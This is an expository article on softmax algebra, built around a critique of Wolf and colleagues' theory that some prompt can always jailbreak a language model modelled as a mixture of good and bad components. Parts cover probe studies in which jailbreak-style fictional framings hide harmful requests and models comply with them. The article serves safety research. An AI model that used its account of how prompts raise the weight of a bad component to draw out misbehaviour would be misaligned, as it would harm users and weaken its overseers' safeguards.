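# How the softmax of a language model carries clusters of hidden states into output probabilities

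## From hidden state to next-token probabilities

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To do this, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers for each position in the text. This list, treated as a vector, is called a hidden state. To study how a model represents a trait such as rudeness or deceit, researchers collect hidden states from texts that show the trait and texts that show its opposite. The two groups of hidden states often occupy different regions of the vector space.

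Finding good and bad clusters in a model's hidden states does not necessarily mean that its output is a weighted average of a good part and a bad part. The softmax, the last operation before the output, turns sums of vectors into products of probabilities, and the product of a good part and a bad part can be very different from their average. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) based a theory of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its trained restraint) on the assumption that the output is such an average. They cited clusters in the hidden states of Meta's LLaMA models as evidence that real models come close to this form.

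### The output layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in *Speech and Language Processing*. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. This vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, which the model learned in training. Each layer then adds two vectors to it. An attention component adds information from other positions, and a feedforward component adds the output of a small network that works on this position alone. The final vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added, and a model can have 12 to 96 layers or more.

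One last normalisation follows. The model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. What comes out is the final hidden state, h. The unembedding matrix U holds one row u_i for every token i in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that row with h is the token's score, or logit:

z_i = u_i · h, or for all tokens at once, z = Uh.

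In many models the rows of U are simply the input embeddings over again. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax makes probabilities of them by taking exponentials, which are always positive, and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) writes the log of the softmax denominator as a function of the hidden state, A(h) = log Σ_j exp(z_j), so that p_i = exp(u_i · h − A(h)). The program then samples a token from p or takes the most likely one, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position.

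The form with A(h) makes it easy to see how much of this is linear. Take logarithms, and log p_i = u_i · h − A(h). Apart from A(h), which is the same for every token, the log-probabilities are linear in h. In a comparison of two tokens A(h) drops out altogether:

log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j = (u_i − u_j) · h.

This quantity, the log-odds of token i against token j, is an exactly linear function of the final hidden state.

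The final hidden state h, the vector after the last normalisation, is not a linear function of anything earlier in the network. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to calling the whole residual stream linear because it is a sum, since each contribution to the sum depends non-linearly on the ones below it. If someone adds a vector v to the stream in a middle layer, every later layer computes something new, and v does not reach the top unchanged. The note also points out that if being a sum were enough, a network with no residual stream would count as linear too, because its last state is a weighted sum of layer outputs, with weight one on the last layer and zero on the others. The note does accept that predictions are log-linear in the last layer. The algebra that follows therefore applies to h, and applying it to any earlier state needs a separate argument.

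### Clusters and flat boundaries

A cluster is a group of vectors that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Defining clusters by behaviour first requires labels. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a score for each behaviour, between −1 (very negative) and +1 (very positive). Hidden states cluster by behaviour if those from low-scoring sentences occupy a different region from those from high-scoring sentences.

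Two groups of hidden states are linearly separable if there is a direction w and a number b for which w · h + b is positive for every state in one group and negative for every state in the other. The boundary, where w · h + b = 0, is flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The distance from the boundary to the nearest states is the margin. Separable groups need not be distinct clusters, since a plane through the middle of a single cluster also divides it into two separable groups. Separation is also easy in high dimensions, because a flat boundary can split d + 1 points in general position in d dimensions into any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. Separating a few hundred texts in a space of several thousand dimensions therefore means little unless the same boundary also separates texts that weren't used to find it.

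Researchers usually find the direction w with a probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled hidden states. Park and colleagues define it by logistic regression, where the probability that the concept is present, given h, is σ(w · h + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Such a probe is not part of the model. Its definition does not involve U, and the model need not use the direction it finds.

A classifier can also draw its boundary in the space of output probabilities. In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) asked why such simple classifiers do well on text, using film reviews, sorted into favourable and unfavourable, as their running example. Given the true next-word probabilities after a review, one could check whether ":)" or ":(" is more probable. This is a linear classifier on p, with weight 1 on ":)", −1 on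 ":(" and 0 on all other tokens. They note that most of the probability after a finished review goes to words that start sentences, such as "The", so they append "This movie is" to the review and put weights on adjectives like "good" and "boring".

In a softmax model, p_i exceeds p_j exactly when (u_i − u_j) · h is positive. Comparing the probabilities of two tokens, such as the two smileys, is therefore the same as applying a linear probe with direction u_i − u_j to the hidden state, and the boundary is flat in hidden space. When the boundary depends on a weighted sum of many words' probabilities, with weights v_i, it consists of the states where Σ_i v_i exp(u_i · h) = 0, which generally form a curved surface. So the hidden states can be linearly separable when the probabilities are not, or the other way round.

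### What the softmax does to a sum

Suppose two vectors of logits, a and b, and add them. Since exp(a_i + b_i) = exp(a_i) exp(b_i), the softmax of the sum is

softmax(a + b)_i = p_i q_i / Σ_j p_j q_j, where p = softmax(a) and q = softmax(b).

If p and q are the softmaxes of the logits a and b, the softmax of a + b is the normalised product of p and q, obtained by multiplying them token by token and rescaling the result to sum to one. A linear map would give p + q, which is not a distribution because its entries sum to two. Weighted averages are a fairer test of linearity, since tp + (1 − t)q, with t between 0 and 1, is a distribution, called a mixture of p and q. The softmax of ta + (1 − t)b is instead proportional to p_i^t q_i^(1−t), a weighted geometric mean rather than the mixture's arithmetic mean. Because z = Uh is linear, the same holds when averaging hidden states instead of logits.

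Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because each exponential and their total are multiplied by the same factor, exp(c). Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) prove in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that two sets of logits for a context give the same distribution if and only if they differ by a constant, so only the differences between logits matter. Hidden states can therefore differ in ways that don't affect the output. If every hidden state has an extra entry and every row of U has a 1 in that position, the entry adds the same amount to every logit. Two groups of states that differ only in this entry can be arbitrarily far apart, and a probe will separate them perfectly, but their next-token probabilities are identical.

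None of this stopped Finlayson, in *The Softmax Function is Linear*, from defending the claim in his title, to the disbelief of most of the people who answered his poll on Twitter. His proof is short and it is correct. Linearity is a property of a map between two vector spaces, and a vector space may have any addition and any scaling that obey the axioms. The logits have the usual ones. For the distributions with strictly positive entries Finlayson chooses these:

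- addition: p ⊕ q is the normalised product of p and q;
- scaling: λ ⊗ p raises each entry of p to the power λ and rescales the result to sum to one.

The distributions form a vector space under these operations. The uniform distribution acts as zero, since multiplying by it and rescaling changes nothing, and the negative of p is the distribution proportional to 1/p_i. Requiring positive entries excludes no model output, because a softmax of finite logits never gives an exact zero. Softmax is a linear map into this space. It is additive, softmax(a + b) = softmax(a) ⊕ softmax(b), by the product formula above, and homogeneous, softmax(λa) = λ ⊗ softmax(a), because exp(λa_i) = exp(a_i)^λ. U is also linear, so the map from h to p is linear in this sense, and the distributions that a model can produce form a linear subspace of the vector space.

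Adjusting a chatbot's temperature is a familiar example of scaling. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines the temperature τ as a number that divides the logits before the softmax. In Finlayson's terms, this is scaling by 1/τ, which raises all the probabilities to the power 1/τ. Higher temperatures push the output towards the uniform distribution, which is the zero of the space.

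Statisticians have long used Finlayson's two operations, which they call perturbation and powering, to work with proportions such as the shares of different microbes in a sample. The operations belong to a geometry that goes back to John Aitchison in 1982. Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*, spell out the link to the softmax. Subtracting the mean of all the logits from each logit gives log p_i minus the mean of all the log p_j. Logits and log-ratios of probabilities are therefore the same coordinates, up to a constant added to every logit. Adding that constant doesn't change the probabilities, and subtracting the mean is a linear map that sends this shift to zero.

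### Father, mother, friend

A three-word example shows how much the two kinds of addition can differ. Park and colleagues use the opening "He is my", with father, mother and friend among the possible next words. A toy model with only these three words in its vocabulary could have hidden states with two entries, and the rows of U could be (1, 0) for father, (0, 1) for mother and (0.75, 0.75) for friend. In this model, the hidden state is (4, 0) after "He is my" and (0, 4) after "She is my".

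| | Logits (father, mother, friend) | Probabilities (father, mother, friend) | Father or mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "He is my" | (4, 0, 3) | (0.72, 0.01, 0.27) | 0.73 |
| After "She is my" | (0, 4, 3) | (0.01, 0.72, 0.27) | 0.73 |
| Midpoint of the hidden states | (2, 2, 3) | (0.21, 0.21, 0.58) | 0.42 |
| Average of the two distributions | | (0.37, 0.37, 0.27) | 0.73 |

At the midpoint, "friend" is by far the most likely word, although it was not the most likely in either state. This is because the midpoint probabilities are proportional to the geometric means of the probabilities in the two states. For "father" the geometric mean is the square root of 0.721 × 0.013, about 0.098, and "mother" has the same value. For "friend" it is 0.265, because both states give it that probability. Dividing the three values by their sum, 0.461, gives 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. A word that is very unlikely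 in one state has a low geometric mean even if the other state gives it a high probability. The example includes "friend" because with only "father" and "mother", the midpoint and the average of the two distributions would both give each word a probability of one half, hiding the difference between the two methods.

In the toy model, a hidden state of about (−0.65, −0.65) produces the average distribution, but it lies on the far side of the origin from both of the original states. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so in general no hidden state produces the average of two outputs. If the two vectors are averaged before a normalisation that only fixes the vector's length, here at 4, the normalisation stretches their midpoint from (2, 2) to about (2.83, 2.83), and the probability of "friend" rises further, to 0.67.

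Park and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They moved in a straight line from the hidden state of a context that called for "Paris" to that of one that called for "Berlin". Near the midpoint, both city names lost probability, and words that suited both contexts, such as "the" and "called", gained it. In a model that matches images to captions, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog. They liken the midpoint to a logical AND and the mixture to an OR, and they attribute the difference to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that depends on their order. The midpoint state minimises the average divergence from its output to the two end points, which is large when the output gives probability to a word that is unlikely at one of them. The mixture minimises the average divergence from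 the end points to itself, which is large when the mixture gives little probability to a word that is likely at either one.

### Which addition

The softmax is linear under only one of the two ways of adding distributions. Which way is relevant depends on what one wants to know about the output.

The product is a good choice when ratios are what matter. Yamada and colleagues even claim that Aitchison's geometry is not a modelling choice, because no other geometry respects the fact that only ratios carry information. This is reasonable for microbe samples, where the total count depends on how long the sequencing machine ran. In a language model, the geometry suits comparisons of one token with another. At the midpoint of two hidden states, the log-odds of every pair of tokens are exactly the average of their values at the two states. For example, the log-odds of father against mother go from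 +4 to −4, with 0 at the midpoint, and those of father against friend go from +1 to −3, with −1 at the midpoint.

Questions about behaviour are usually of another sort. They ask how likely the model is to produce any of a whole set of outputs, such as insults, and the probability of a set is a sum over its members. Mixtures respect such sums and products do not. Both states in the example give a probability of 0.73 to a word for a parent, and so does their average, but the midpoint gives 0.42. The theory of Wolf and colleagues needs the mixture for precisely this reason. They write the model's distribution over sentences as

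P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

with an ill-behaved component P₋ of weight α and a well-behaved component P₊. The expected behaviour score of P is then α times the score of P₋ plus (1 − α) times the score of P₊. A prompt changes the weights, and their main theorem says, under an assumption about how distinct the components are, that some prompt can drive the weight of P₋ towards one however small α was at the start. With a normalised product in place of the mixture the first step of that argument already fails, because the expected score of a product is not a weighted average of the scores of its factors.

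Wolf and colleagues observe that one can write any language model as a mixture over the sources of its training text and then sort those sources into two groups. Such a mixture exists whatever the hidden states are. The substantive claim is that the clusters found in hidden space correspond to the components of a mixture, and the softmax is an obstacle to that correspondence.

If a model's hidden states fall into a good and a bad group, two questions arise about its output. The first is whether someone who saw only the probabilities could still tell the groups apart. The second is whether the output is a weighted average of two distributions, one for the good group and one for the bad.

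## Good and bad clusters in LLaMA, and a power series for the softmax

In an appendix to their paper, Wolf and colleagues try to derive a weighted average of outputs from clusters of hidden states. They first show that LLaMA's hidden states separate by behaviour, though this separation may reflect the content of the test statements more than the model's behaviour. They then expand the softmax as a power series and sort its terms into a bad part and a good part that add up to the output. The algebra is correct, but either part can be negative, and their sizes depend on a constant that has no effect on the output.

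### What separates in LLaMA

The statements came from a dataset that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. It covers more than 100 behaviours, including agreeableness, opposition to immigration and a desire to acquire power. For each behaviour it has 500 prompts on the desired side and 500 on the undesired side, each asking whether the model would say a certain statement. Wolf and colleagues suspected that the yes-or-no format could contribute to the clusters, so they kept only the statement, for example "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect". They ran the statements through LLaMA, recorded the hidden state at the last token, and trained a support vector machine (a classifier that separates classes by the boundary with the widest margin) to tell the two sides apart.

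Across 100 behaviours, the classifier's average accuracy was 95.18% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 95.61% in the 13-billion-parameter model. Accuracy varied considerably between behaviours, with standard deviations of 4.74 and 4.52 points respectively. In the smaller model, for example, the classifier got 99.3% of the agreeableness statements right and 92.8% of those about whether humans are watching.

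The hidden states of the smaller LLaMA have 4,096 entries and there are only 1,000 statements, so a flat boundary that fitted all the statements would mean little by itself. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, a study of 11 models, and dropped two groups of texts with fewer than 4,000 samples each. Wolf and colleagues instead use five-fold cross-validation, which trains the classifier on four fifths of the statements and scores it on the remaining fifth. With random labels it would get about half of those right, so a score of 95% means that the states have something in common beyond the training examples.

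It is less clear what the members of each cluster have in common. Statements praising kindness and cruelty use different words, and a classifier using only the text could probably separate many such pairs. LLaMA was also only reading these statements, which is different from behaving well or badly. Comparing the classifier with one trained on the text alone would show how much the hidden states add. The appendix reports no such comparison, but several later papers make one for other subjects, with very different results.

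*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a classifier based only on the frequencies of words and word pairs. It scored 0.904 on toxic language, where the score is the chance that it ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. On sentiment, word counts scored 0.83 and a classifier on model representations scored 0.97. The gap comes from phrases such as "not bad", whose meaning is not in the individual words. Hidden states added much less in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). They predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly at most about three percentage points better than the best predictor built from the prompt, which was within the noise. A probe for questions about events after the model's training cutoff scored 98.2%, but features of the text alone gave 94% to 95%, because the question usually mentioned the year.

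*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Its probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with perfect accuracy about 80% of the way through the network, and a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states showed three clean clusters. The format of the tasks explained all of this separation. The model did not reason differently across the three groups, and interventions on the hidden states showed no functional link between the clusters and the reasoning.

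LLaMA's clusters for agreeableness or immigration are unlikely to be as empty as that, since Wolf and colleagues had at least removed the most obvious difference in format. The safest reading is that the clusters reflect which side a statement takes. That is a property of the text, so claims about the model's own behavior would need separate evidence.

### Clusters in newer models

Researchers have since found good and bad clusters in chat models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Saglam and colleagues looked at the final layer, where the softmax algebra applies most directly. They used harmful and harmless requests, some phrased directly and others disguised with the kind of fictional or hypothetical framing that jailbreaks use. Direct harmful and direct harmless requests formed well-separated clusters. The disguised harmful requests overlapped with the disguised harmless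 ones, and the models tended to comply with the harmful ones. Even so, a small neural network trained on the final-layer states of Llama 3.1 8B distinguished harmful from harmless requests, including disguised ones, with a score of 0.98 on the same scale as above. The final layer can therefore hold usable information about harm even when the model's answer shows no sign of it.

Safety training seems to create much of this structure. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested a detector of harmful queries on Google's Gemma models. The detector averaged 68% on the base version of Gemma-7B and 94% on the version with instruction and safety training. On the base version, it missed every query in one standard set of harmful requests. The LLaMA models in Wolf and colleagues' appendix had no safety training, but their statements still separated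 at 95%, which fits the view that those clusters come from content.

The choice of hidden state also makes a large difference. A chat model wraps the user's instruction in a template, so a few fixed markers stand between the instruction and the reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the state at the last token of the instruction with the state at the last marker of the template, in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At each position they computed one cluster centre from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless instructions that it accepted. They then looked at harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

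At the end of the instruction, the misfits lay closer to the cluster centre that matched their content, so a harmful instruction was grouped with other harmful ones even if the model went on to comply. At the end of the template, the misfits lay closer to the instructions that the model had treated in the same way, though in Llama 2 this reversal appeared only in the later layers. A single model can thus have one pair of clusters for harmful and harmless content and, a few tokens later, another for refusal and compliance.

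Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar dependence on position in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took final-layer states for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and projected them onto two dimensions. The two groups partly overlapped just before the reasoning began. By the point just before the answer, the distance between their centres had grown from 15.2 to 64.1 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, from 18.6 to 49.6 in a Llama-based version of DeepSeek's R1, and from 8.5 to 59.1 in a Qwen-based one.

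In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the model computes the first word of its reply at the end of the template, so clusters there have an obvious way to affect the output. At the end of the instruction, the next token is a template marker, which the program supplies whatever the probabilities are. The LLaMA states come from the end of a statement, where a full stop or the beginning of a new sentence is a likely continuation whether the statement is kind or cruel. The derivation in the appendix assumes that there are bad tokens at this position, but it is not obvious which tokens those would be.

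### Expanding the exponential

Wolf and colleagues needed to treat the model as an additive mixture to prove that, for any bad behaviour it has not lost entirely, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. They argue for such a mixture in general from the sources of the training text, and they meant the clusters to connect it to something observable in a real model.

They acknowledge that the split would follow directly if the softmax were linear. The softmax is linear under Finlayson's form of addition, but this gives the split as a normalised product. The appendix uses a power series to get a sum instead.

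The derivation starts from a hidden state h and a second state h₋ taken from the bad cluster. The good vector is whatever is left over:

h₊ = h − h₋.

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives each token i a good logit a_i = u_i · h₊ and a bad logit b_i = u_i · h₋, which add up to its ordinary logit z_i. Write Z for the softmax denominator and drop the index i. The token's probability is then exp(a + b) / Z. The exponential function has the series

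exp(x) = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …,

and putting a + b in place of x gives powers of a sum, which one can multiply out. The second-order term, for example, becomes a²/2 + ab + b²/2. Apart from the constant 1, every term in the series contains only a, only b, or both. The terms with only b form the bad part:

αP₋(i) = (b + b²/2 + b³/6 + …) / Z.

Everything else goes to the good part, (1 − α)P₊(i), including the constant and the cross terms that contain both logits.

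It remains to show that the bad part is not negligibly small. For a token typical of bad behaviour, Wolf and colleagues compare it with each ingredient of the good part:

- The terms with only a add up to less than the bad part if a is smaller than b. The appendix takes this to hold for bad tokens by construction, since h₋ is meant to be the source of the bad behaviour.
- The cross terms add up to at most (a/b) exp(2b) / Z. The bad part is roughly exp(b) / Z, so the cross terms are less than η times the bad part if (a/b) exp(b) < η.
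- The constant contributes 1/Z, which is less than the bad part if exp(b) is greater than 2. In their measurements the logits of h₋ had an average above 1, so some tokens meet this condition.

Together, these make the good part smaller than 2 + η times the bad part, or

αP₋(i) / ((1 − α)P₊(i)) > 1/(2 + η).

For η = 1, this bound guarantees that the bad part contributes at least a quarter of the token's probability. Wolf and colleagues kept the derivation in the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. One intermediate line there has η where it should have 1/η, but the final bound is correct.

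### Adding the terms back up

There is no need to estimate the groups of terms, because each has a simple exact sum. The terms with only b sum to exp(b) − 1, those with only a sum to exp(a) − 1, and the cross terms sum to the product (exp(a) − 1)(exp(b) − 1). Dividing the first of these by the total, exp(a + b), gives the bad part's share of the token's probability:

share = exp(−a) × (1 − exp(−b)).

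The following table gives the share of each group for five pairs of logits.

| Good logit a | Bad logit b | Constant | Only a | Only b (bad part) | Cross terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 5% | 0% | 86% | 9% |
| 2 | 3 | 1% | 4% | 13% | 82% |
| 0 | 3 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| −1 | 3 | 14% | −9% | 258% | −163% |
| 2 | −1 | 37% | 235% | −23% | −149% |

In the first row, the expansion works as intended, and most of the token's probability comes from the bad part. In the second row, the bad logit is the same and still larger than the good one, but the bad part contributes only 13%. The cross terms, which belong to neither vector, account for 82%. Assigning them to the good part is a choice, since it would be equally valid algebraically to assign them to the bad part.

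The condition in the appendix, which is meant to exclude cases like the second row, is very strict. With η = 1, a must be below 0.15 when b is 3, and below 0.034 when b is 5. The more strongly the bad vector favours a token, the smaller the good vector's logit for that token must be. The condition is this strict partly because the proof's estimate of the cross terms is loose. The exact ratio of the cross terms to the bad part is exp(a) − 1, which does not depend on b, so for η = 1 it is enough that a is below 0.69. The result is therefore somewhat stronger than the paper claims. But a good logit of 0.69 only doubles the token's exponential, which is a small effect in a language model, where two tokens with probabilities of one half and one in 100,000 have logits about 11 apart.

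For positive b, the bad part's share never exceeds exp(−a), so at a = 5 it is below 1% however bad the token is.

### Negative probabilities

The last two rows of the table contain negative numbers, so they are not probability distributions. If b is negative, exp(b) − 1 is negative, and so is the bad part. This will happen to many tokens, since a hidden state normally gives some tokens negative logits. The good part, (exp(z) − exp(b) + 1)/Z, is negative whenever exp(z) is smaller than exp(b) − 1. This happens roughly when the token has a lower logit at the current state h than at the reference state h₋.

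We would expect this of a bad token when the model is in a good state. The three-word model with father, mother and friend gives an example. None of its words is bad, but the hidden states after "He is my" and "She is my" can stand in for the two clusters. Let h = (4, 0) be the state after "He is my" and h₋ = (0, 4) the state after "She is my". The good vector is then (4, −4), and the expansion gives the following.

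| | Father | Mother | Friend | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output after "He is my" | 0.721 | 0.013 | 0.265 | 1.000 |
| "Bad" part | 0.000 | 0.708 | 0.252 | 0.960 |
| "Good" part | 0.721 | −0.695 | 0.013 | 0.040 |

The two parts must add up to the output. But the part for the "She is my" cluster has a weight of 0.96 in a state from the other cluster. It contributes 0.708 to the probability of "mother", although the model's actual probability is 0.013, so the other part has to contribute −0.695.

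The proof does not apply to this case, because its estimate of the cross terms assumes that a lies between 0 and b. The proof covers bad tokens that the good vector leaves almost unchanged or makes slightly more likely. Such tokens occur when h is close to h₋, so that h₊ is nearly zero and all the good logits are small. The model is then in a bad state, and one can see without a power series that its output is close to that of another bad state.

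The output after "He is my" can still be split into two genuine distributions. One can take the output after "She is my" as the bad component and subtract α times it from the output after "He is my". The remainder is non-negative as long as α is no larger than the smallest ratio, over all words, of the probability after "He is my" to the probability after "She is my". The word "mother" has the smallest ratio, 0.013 to 0.721, so α can be at most 0.018. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the single token with the smallest ratio sets the limit on α. Such a split exists for any two softmax outputs, since all their probabilities are positive, so it is not evidence of clusters.

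### The zero point of the logits

Subtracting 2 from every token's good logit turns the second row of the table (a = 2, b = 3) into the third (a = 0, b = 3). Such a shift leaves the output unchanged, but the bad part's share rises from 13% to 95%. Subtracting 3 from every token's bad logit instead would reduce that share to zero. The output distribution therefore does not determine the size of the bad part.

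Many models have the same output probabilities as a given trained model but different logits, so the outputs don't determine which logits to use. For any text, adding the same vector w to every row of the unembedding matrix adds w · h to every logit and leaves the probabilities unchanged. But it also adds w · h₋ to every bad logit, which changes how the logits divide into good and bad parts. Software commonly shifts the logits too, subtracting the largest from all of them before taking exponentials, to avoid numbers too large for the computer. After that step no logit z = a + b is above zero, so a and b can't both be positive, as the proof requires them to be.

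The same objection applies to the one measurement used in the derivation. Wolf and colleagues rely on the average of the bad logits being greater than 1, but the softmax does not depend on the average of a set of logits.

The clusters also play little role in the expansion. The algebra works for any two vectors that add up to h, so h₋ could be the hidden state of an unrelated text, such as a soup recipe, and the expansion would still attribute part of every output to it. The clusters matter only for the assumption that bad tokens have larger bad logits than good tokens do. The accuracy of a classifier on hidden states does not test this assumption, because the classifier only finds a direction that separates the statements. The effect of that direction on each token's logit depends on the unembedding matrix, which the classifier does not use.

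### Training the two parts separately

Wolf and colleagues claim that the clusters correspond approximately to their mixture, but they do not present the expansion as a proof that language models are mixtures. They state the condition on the ratio of the logits and leave the study of decompositions in actual models to future work. Their theorem assumes a mixture and does not depend on the appendix. In most of their experiments, they instead built the good and bad distributions by training.

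For each behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA once on 450 desired statements, producing a well-behaved model P₊, and once on 450 undesired ones, producing an ill-behaved model P₋. They used LoRA, which adjusts a model through a small number of additional weights. To test whether the two models had learned the difference, they classified each statement by which model assigned it the higher probability. With the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, this classified 95% to 100% of statements correctly in the ten behaviours they list. The 7-billion-parameter version was less accurate on some, with 80% for a desire to acquire data and 84% for a desire to acquire power.

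This test uses only output probabilities, so for these pairs of models one can tell good from bad without looking at hidden states. Both members of a pair are also proper distributions, with no negative entries, and they don't depend on the zero point of the logits. They are therefore much better candidates for P₊ and P₋ than the two halves of the power series.

The researchers then measured the KL divergence between a good model, Llama 2 13B chat, and a bad one, a copy they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. Over replies of eight tokens, the divergence from bad to good stayed at about 20 or more as the preceding text grew longer. A divergence of 20 means that the bad model gives its own replies, on a geometric average, nearly 500 million times the probability that the good model gives them. Some of this may be a difference of style, since the bad model was trained on short statements of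 opinion and the good one was a general chatbot. But the divergence was lower after neutral text and rose again once a disagreeable sentence appeared, so behaviour accounts for much of the difference.

None of this shows that the original model is a mixture of the two. Wolf and colleagues say that there is no natural way to extract the true components from a model, and that their fine-tuned models are stand-ins. They argue that the stand-ins should resemble the true components if the original model had similar text in its training data. This is plausible for the content of the statements, but fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so the softmax of the fine-tuned network need not be a term in any sum that makes up the original network's softmax.

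If the original model is a mixture P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, it must give every text at least α times the probability that the bad component gives it. One could check this, but the smaller α is, the easier the test is to pass. From their experiments on agreeableness and opposition to immigration, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30, which puts α between about one in 65 million and one in 10 trillion. Their theorem allows such small weights, since it holds for any α above zero, but a model could then pass the test with very little of the bad component in it. The test also concerns the probabilities of whole texts, and a split of the next token's probabilities does not show whether the model would pass.

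## Output layers that mix several softmaxes

If a language model's distribution over whole texts is a mixture of a good and a bad component, its next-token distribution is also a mixture, with weights that change at every token. An output layer that averages several softmaxes can produce such a mixture even when a single softmax can't. This design gave the best results in language modelling in 2017, but current large models don't use it.

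### Weights that change with the text

Let s be the text so far and x the next token. If the model is a mixture in the sense of Wolf and colleagues, the text s has probability

P(s) = αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s),

and the same formula holds for the longer text sx. The probability of x after s is P(sx) divided by P(s). Each component's probability of sx is its probability of s times its probability of x after s, so the division gives

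P(x | s) = w(s) P₋(x | s) + (1 − w(s)) P₊(x | s), with w(s) = αP₋(s) / P(s).

This is a weighted average of the two components' next-token distributions. The weight of the bad component starts at α. After that, by Bayes' rule, it is the probability that the text so far came from the bad component. The odds are simpler to work with:

w(s) / (1 − w(s)) = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Each new token multiplies the odds between the two components by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of 1%, and each word that follows is ten times as likely under it as under the good component. Its weight rises to 9% after one word, 50% after two and 91% after three.

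Wolf and colleagues derive this formula for sentences instead of tokens, and their theorem on jailbreaks depends on it. They assume the KL divergence between the components stays above some number β, so a sentence drawn from the bad component multiplies that component's odds by a geometric mean of at least exp(β). The fine-tuned models they used in place of the components had a divergence of about 20, and they estimated the bad component's starting weight at between exp(−30) and exp(−18). With those figures, one or two typical sentences from the bad component would give it most of the weight.

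Text that the model samples from its own distribution has no such effect on average. The expected weight after the next token is the sum over x of P(x | s) w(sx), which equals the current weight, w(s). The bad component loses weight in most samples and gains a great deal in a few. Its weight can rise systematically only if the text comes from elsewhere, such as a user's prompt.

A model that averages two distributions at every token is not necessarily a mixture over texts, which uses one component for each whole text. Suppose one component writes only insults, the other writes only compliments, and they start with equal weights. In a mixture over texts, half of all two-sentence texts contain two insults and half contain two compliments. If the weights instead stay at one half for each sentence, half of the texts contain one insult and one compliment. Averaging at every token gives a mixture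 over texts only if the model updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each token.

### A mixture that one softmax cannot produce

For a transformer to behave like a mixture over texts, its final hidden state must produce the right average after every text, whatever the weight. The toy model with father, mother and friend had hidden states with two entries, just enough to reach any distribution over three words. A hidden state with one entry can't reach all of them. Let the unembeddings be −1 for father, 1 for mother and 0 for friend, and let the hidden state be −2 after "He is my" and 2 after "She is my".

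| | Father | Mother | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "He is my" (h = −2) | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| After "She is my" (h = 2) | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Average of the two distributions | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Midpoint of the hidden states (h = 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After "Sam is my", where Sam could be a man or a woman, the average would be a sensible prediction. But this model can't produce it. Father and mother have equal logits only at h = 0, where friend has the same logit, so the only distribution that gives father and mother equal probability is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). For any h, the probability of friend is the geometric mean of the other two, because its unembedding lies halfway between theirs.

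Because of its position, "friend" can also never be the single most likely word. *Stolen Probability* proves this more generally for any word whose unembedding lies inside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex region that contains them all. No word inside the hull can be more likely than every word on it. This is rarely a problem in high dimensions. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that random points in a high-dimensional space are likely to all be corners of their hull, even when there are far more points than dimensions.

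The missing average is a small case of what Yang and colleagues call the softmax bottleneck. Imagine a table A of the true log-probabilities, with one row for each context and one column for each token. The model's logits form a table of the same size, the product of a matrix of hidden states and the transpose of U. The rank of this product, meaning its number of linearly independent rows, is at most d, the number of entries in h. Adding a constant to every logit in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged and can change the rank by at most one. It follows that if

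d < rank(A) − 1,

the model gives the wrong distribution for at least one context, however powerful the layers below are. In the example, the rows for "He is my", "She is my" and "Sam is my" are linearly independent, so A has rank 3. The hidden state has one entry, and 1 is less than 2.

Yang and colleagues could not prove that the table for a natural language has a high rank, but they give reasons to expect it. The word "north" often comes before "korea" in a news article about international politics and hardly ever in a textbook on American history. They doubt that a few hundred basic meanings could generate all such dependencies by addition and subtraction, and suggest that the rank could be as high as the vocabulary size. The unembedding matrix of Olmo 3 8B, an open model from 2025, has 100,352 rows of 4,096 entries.

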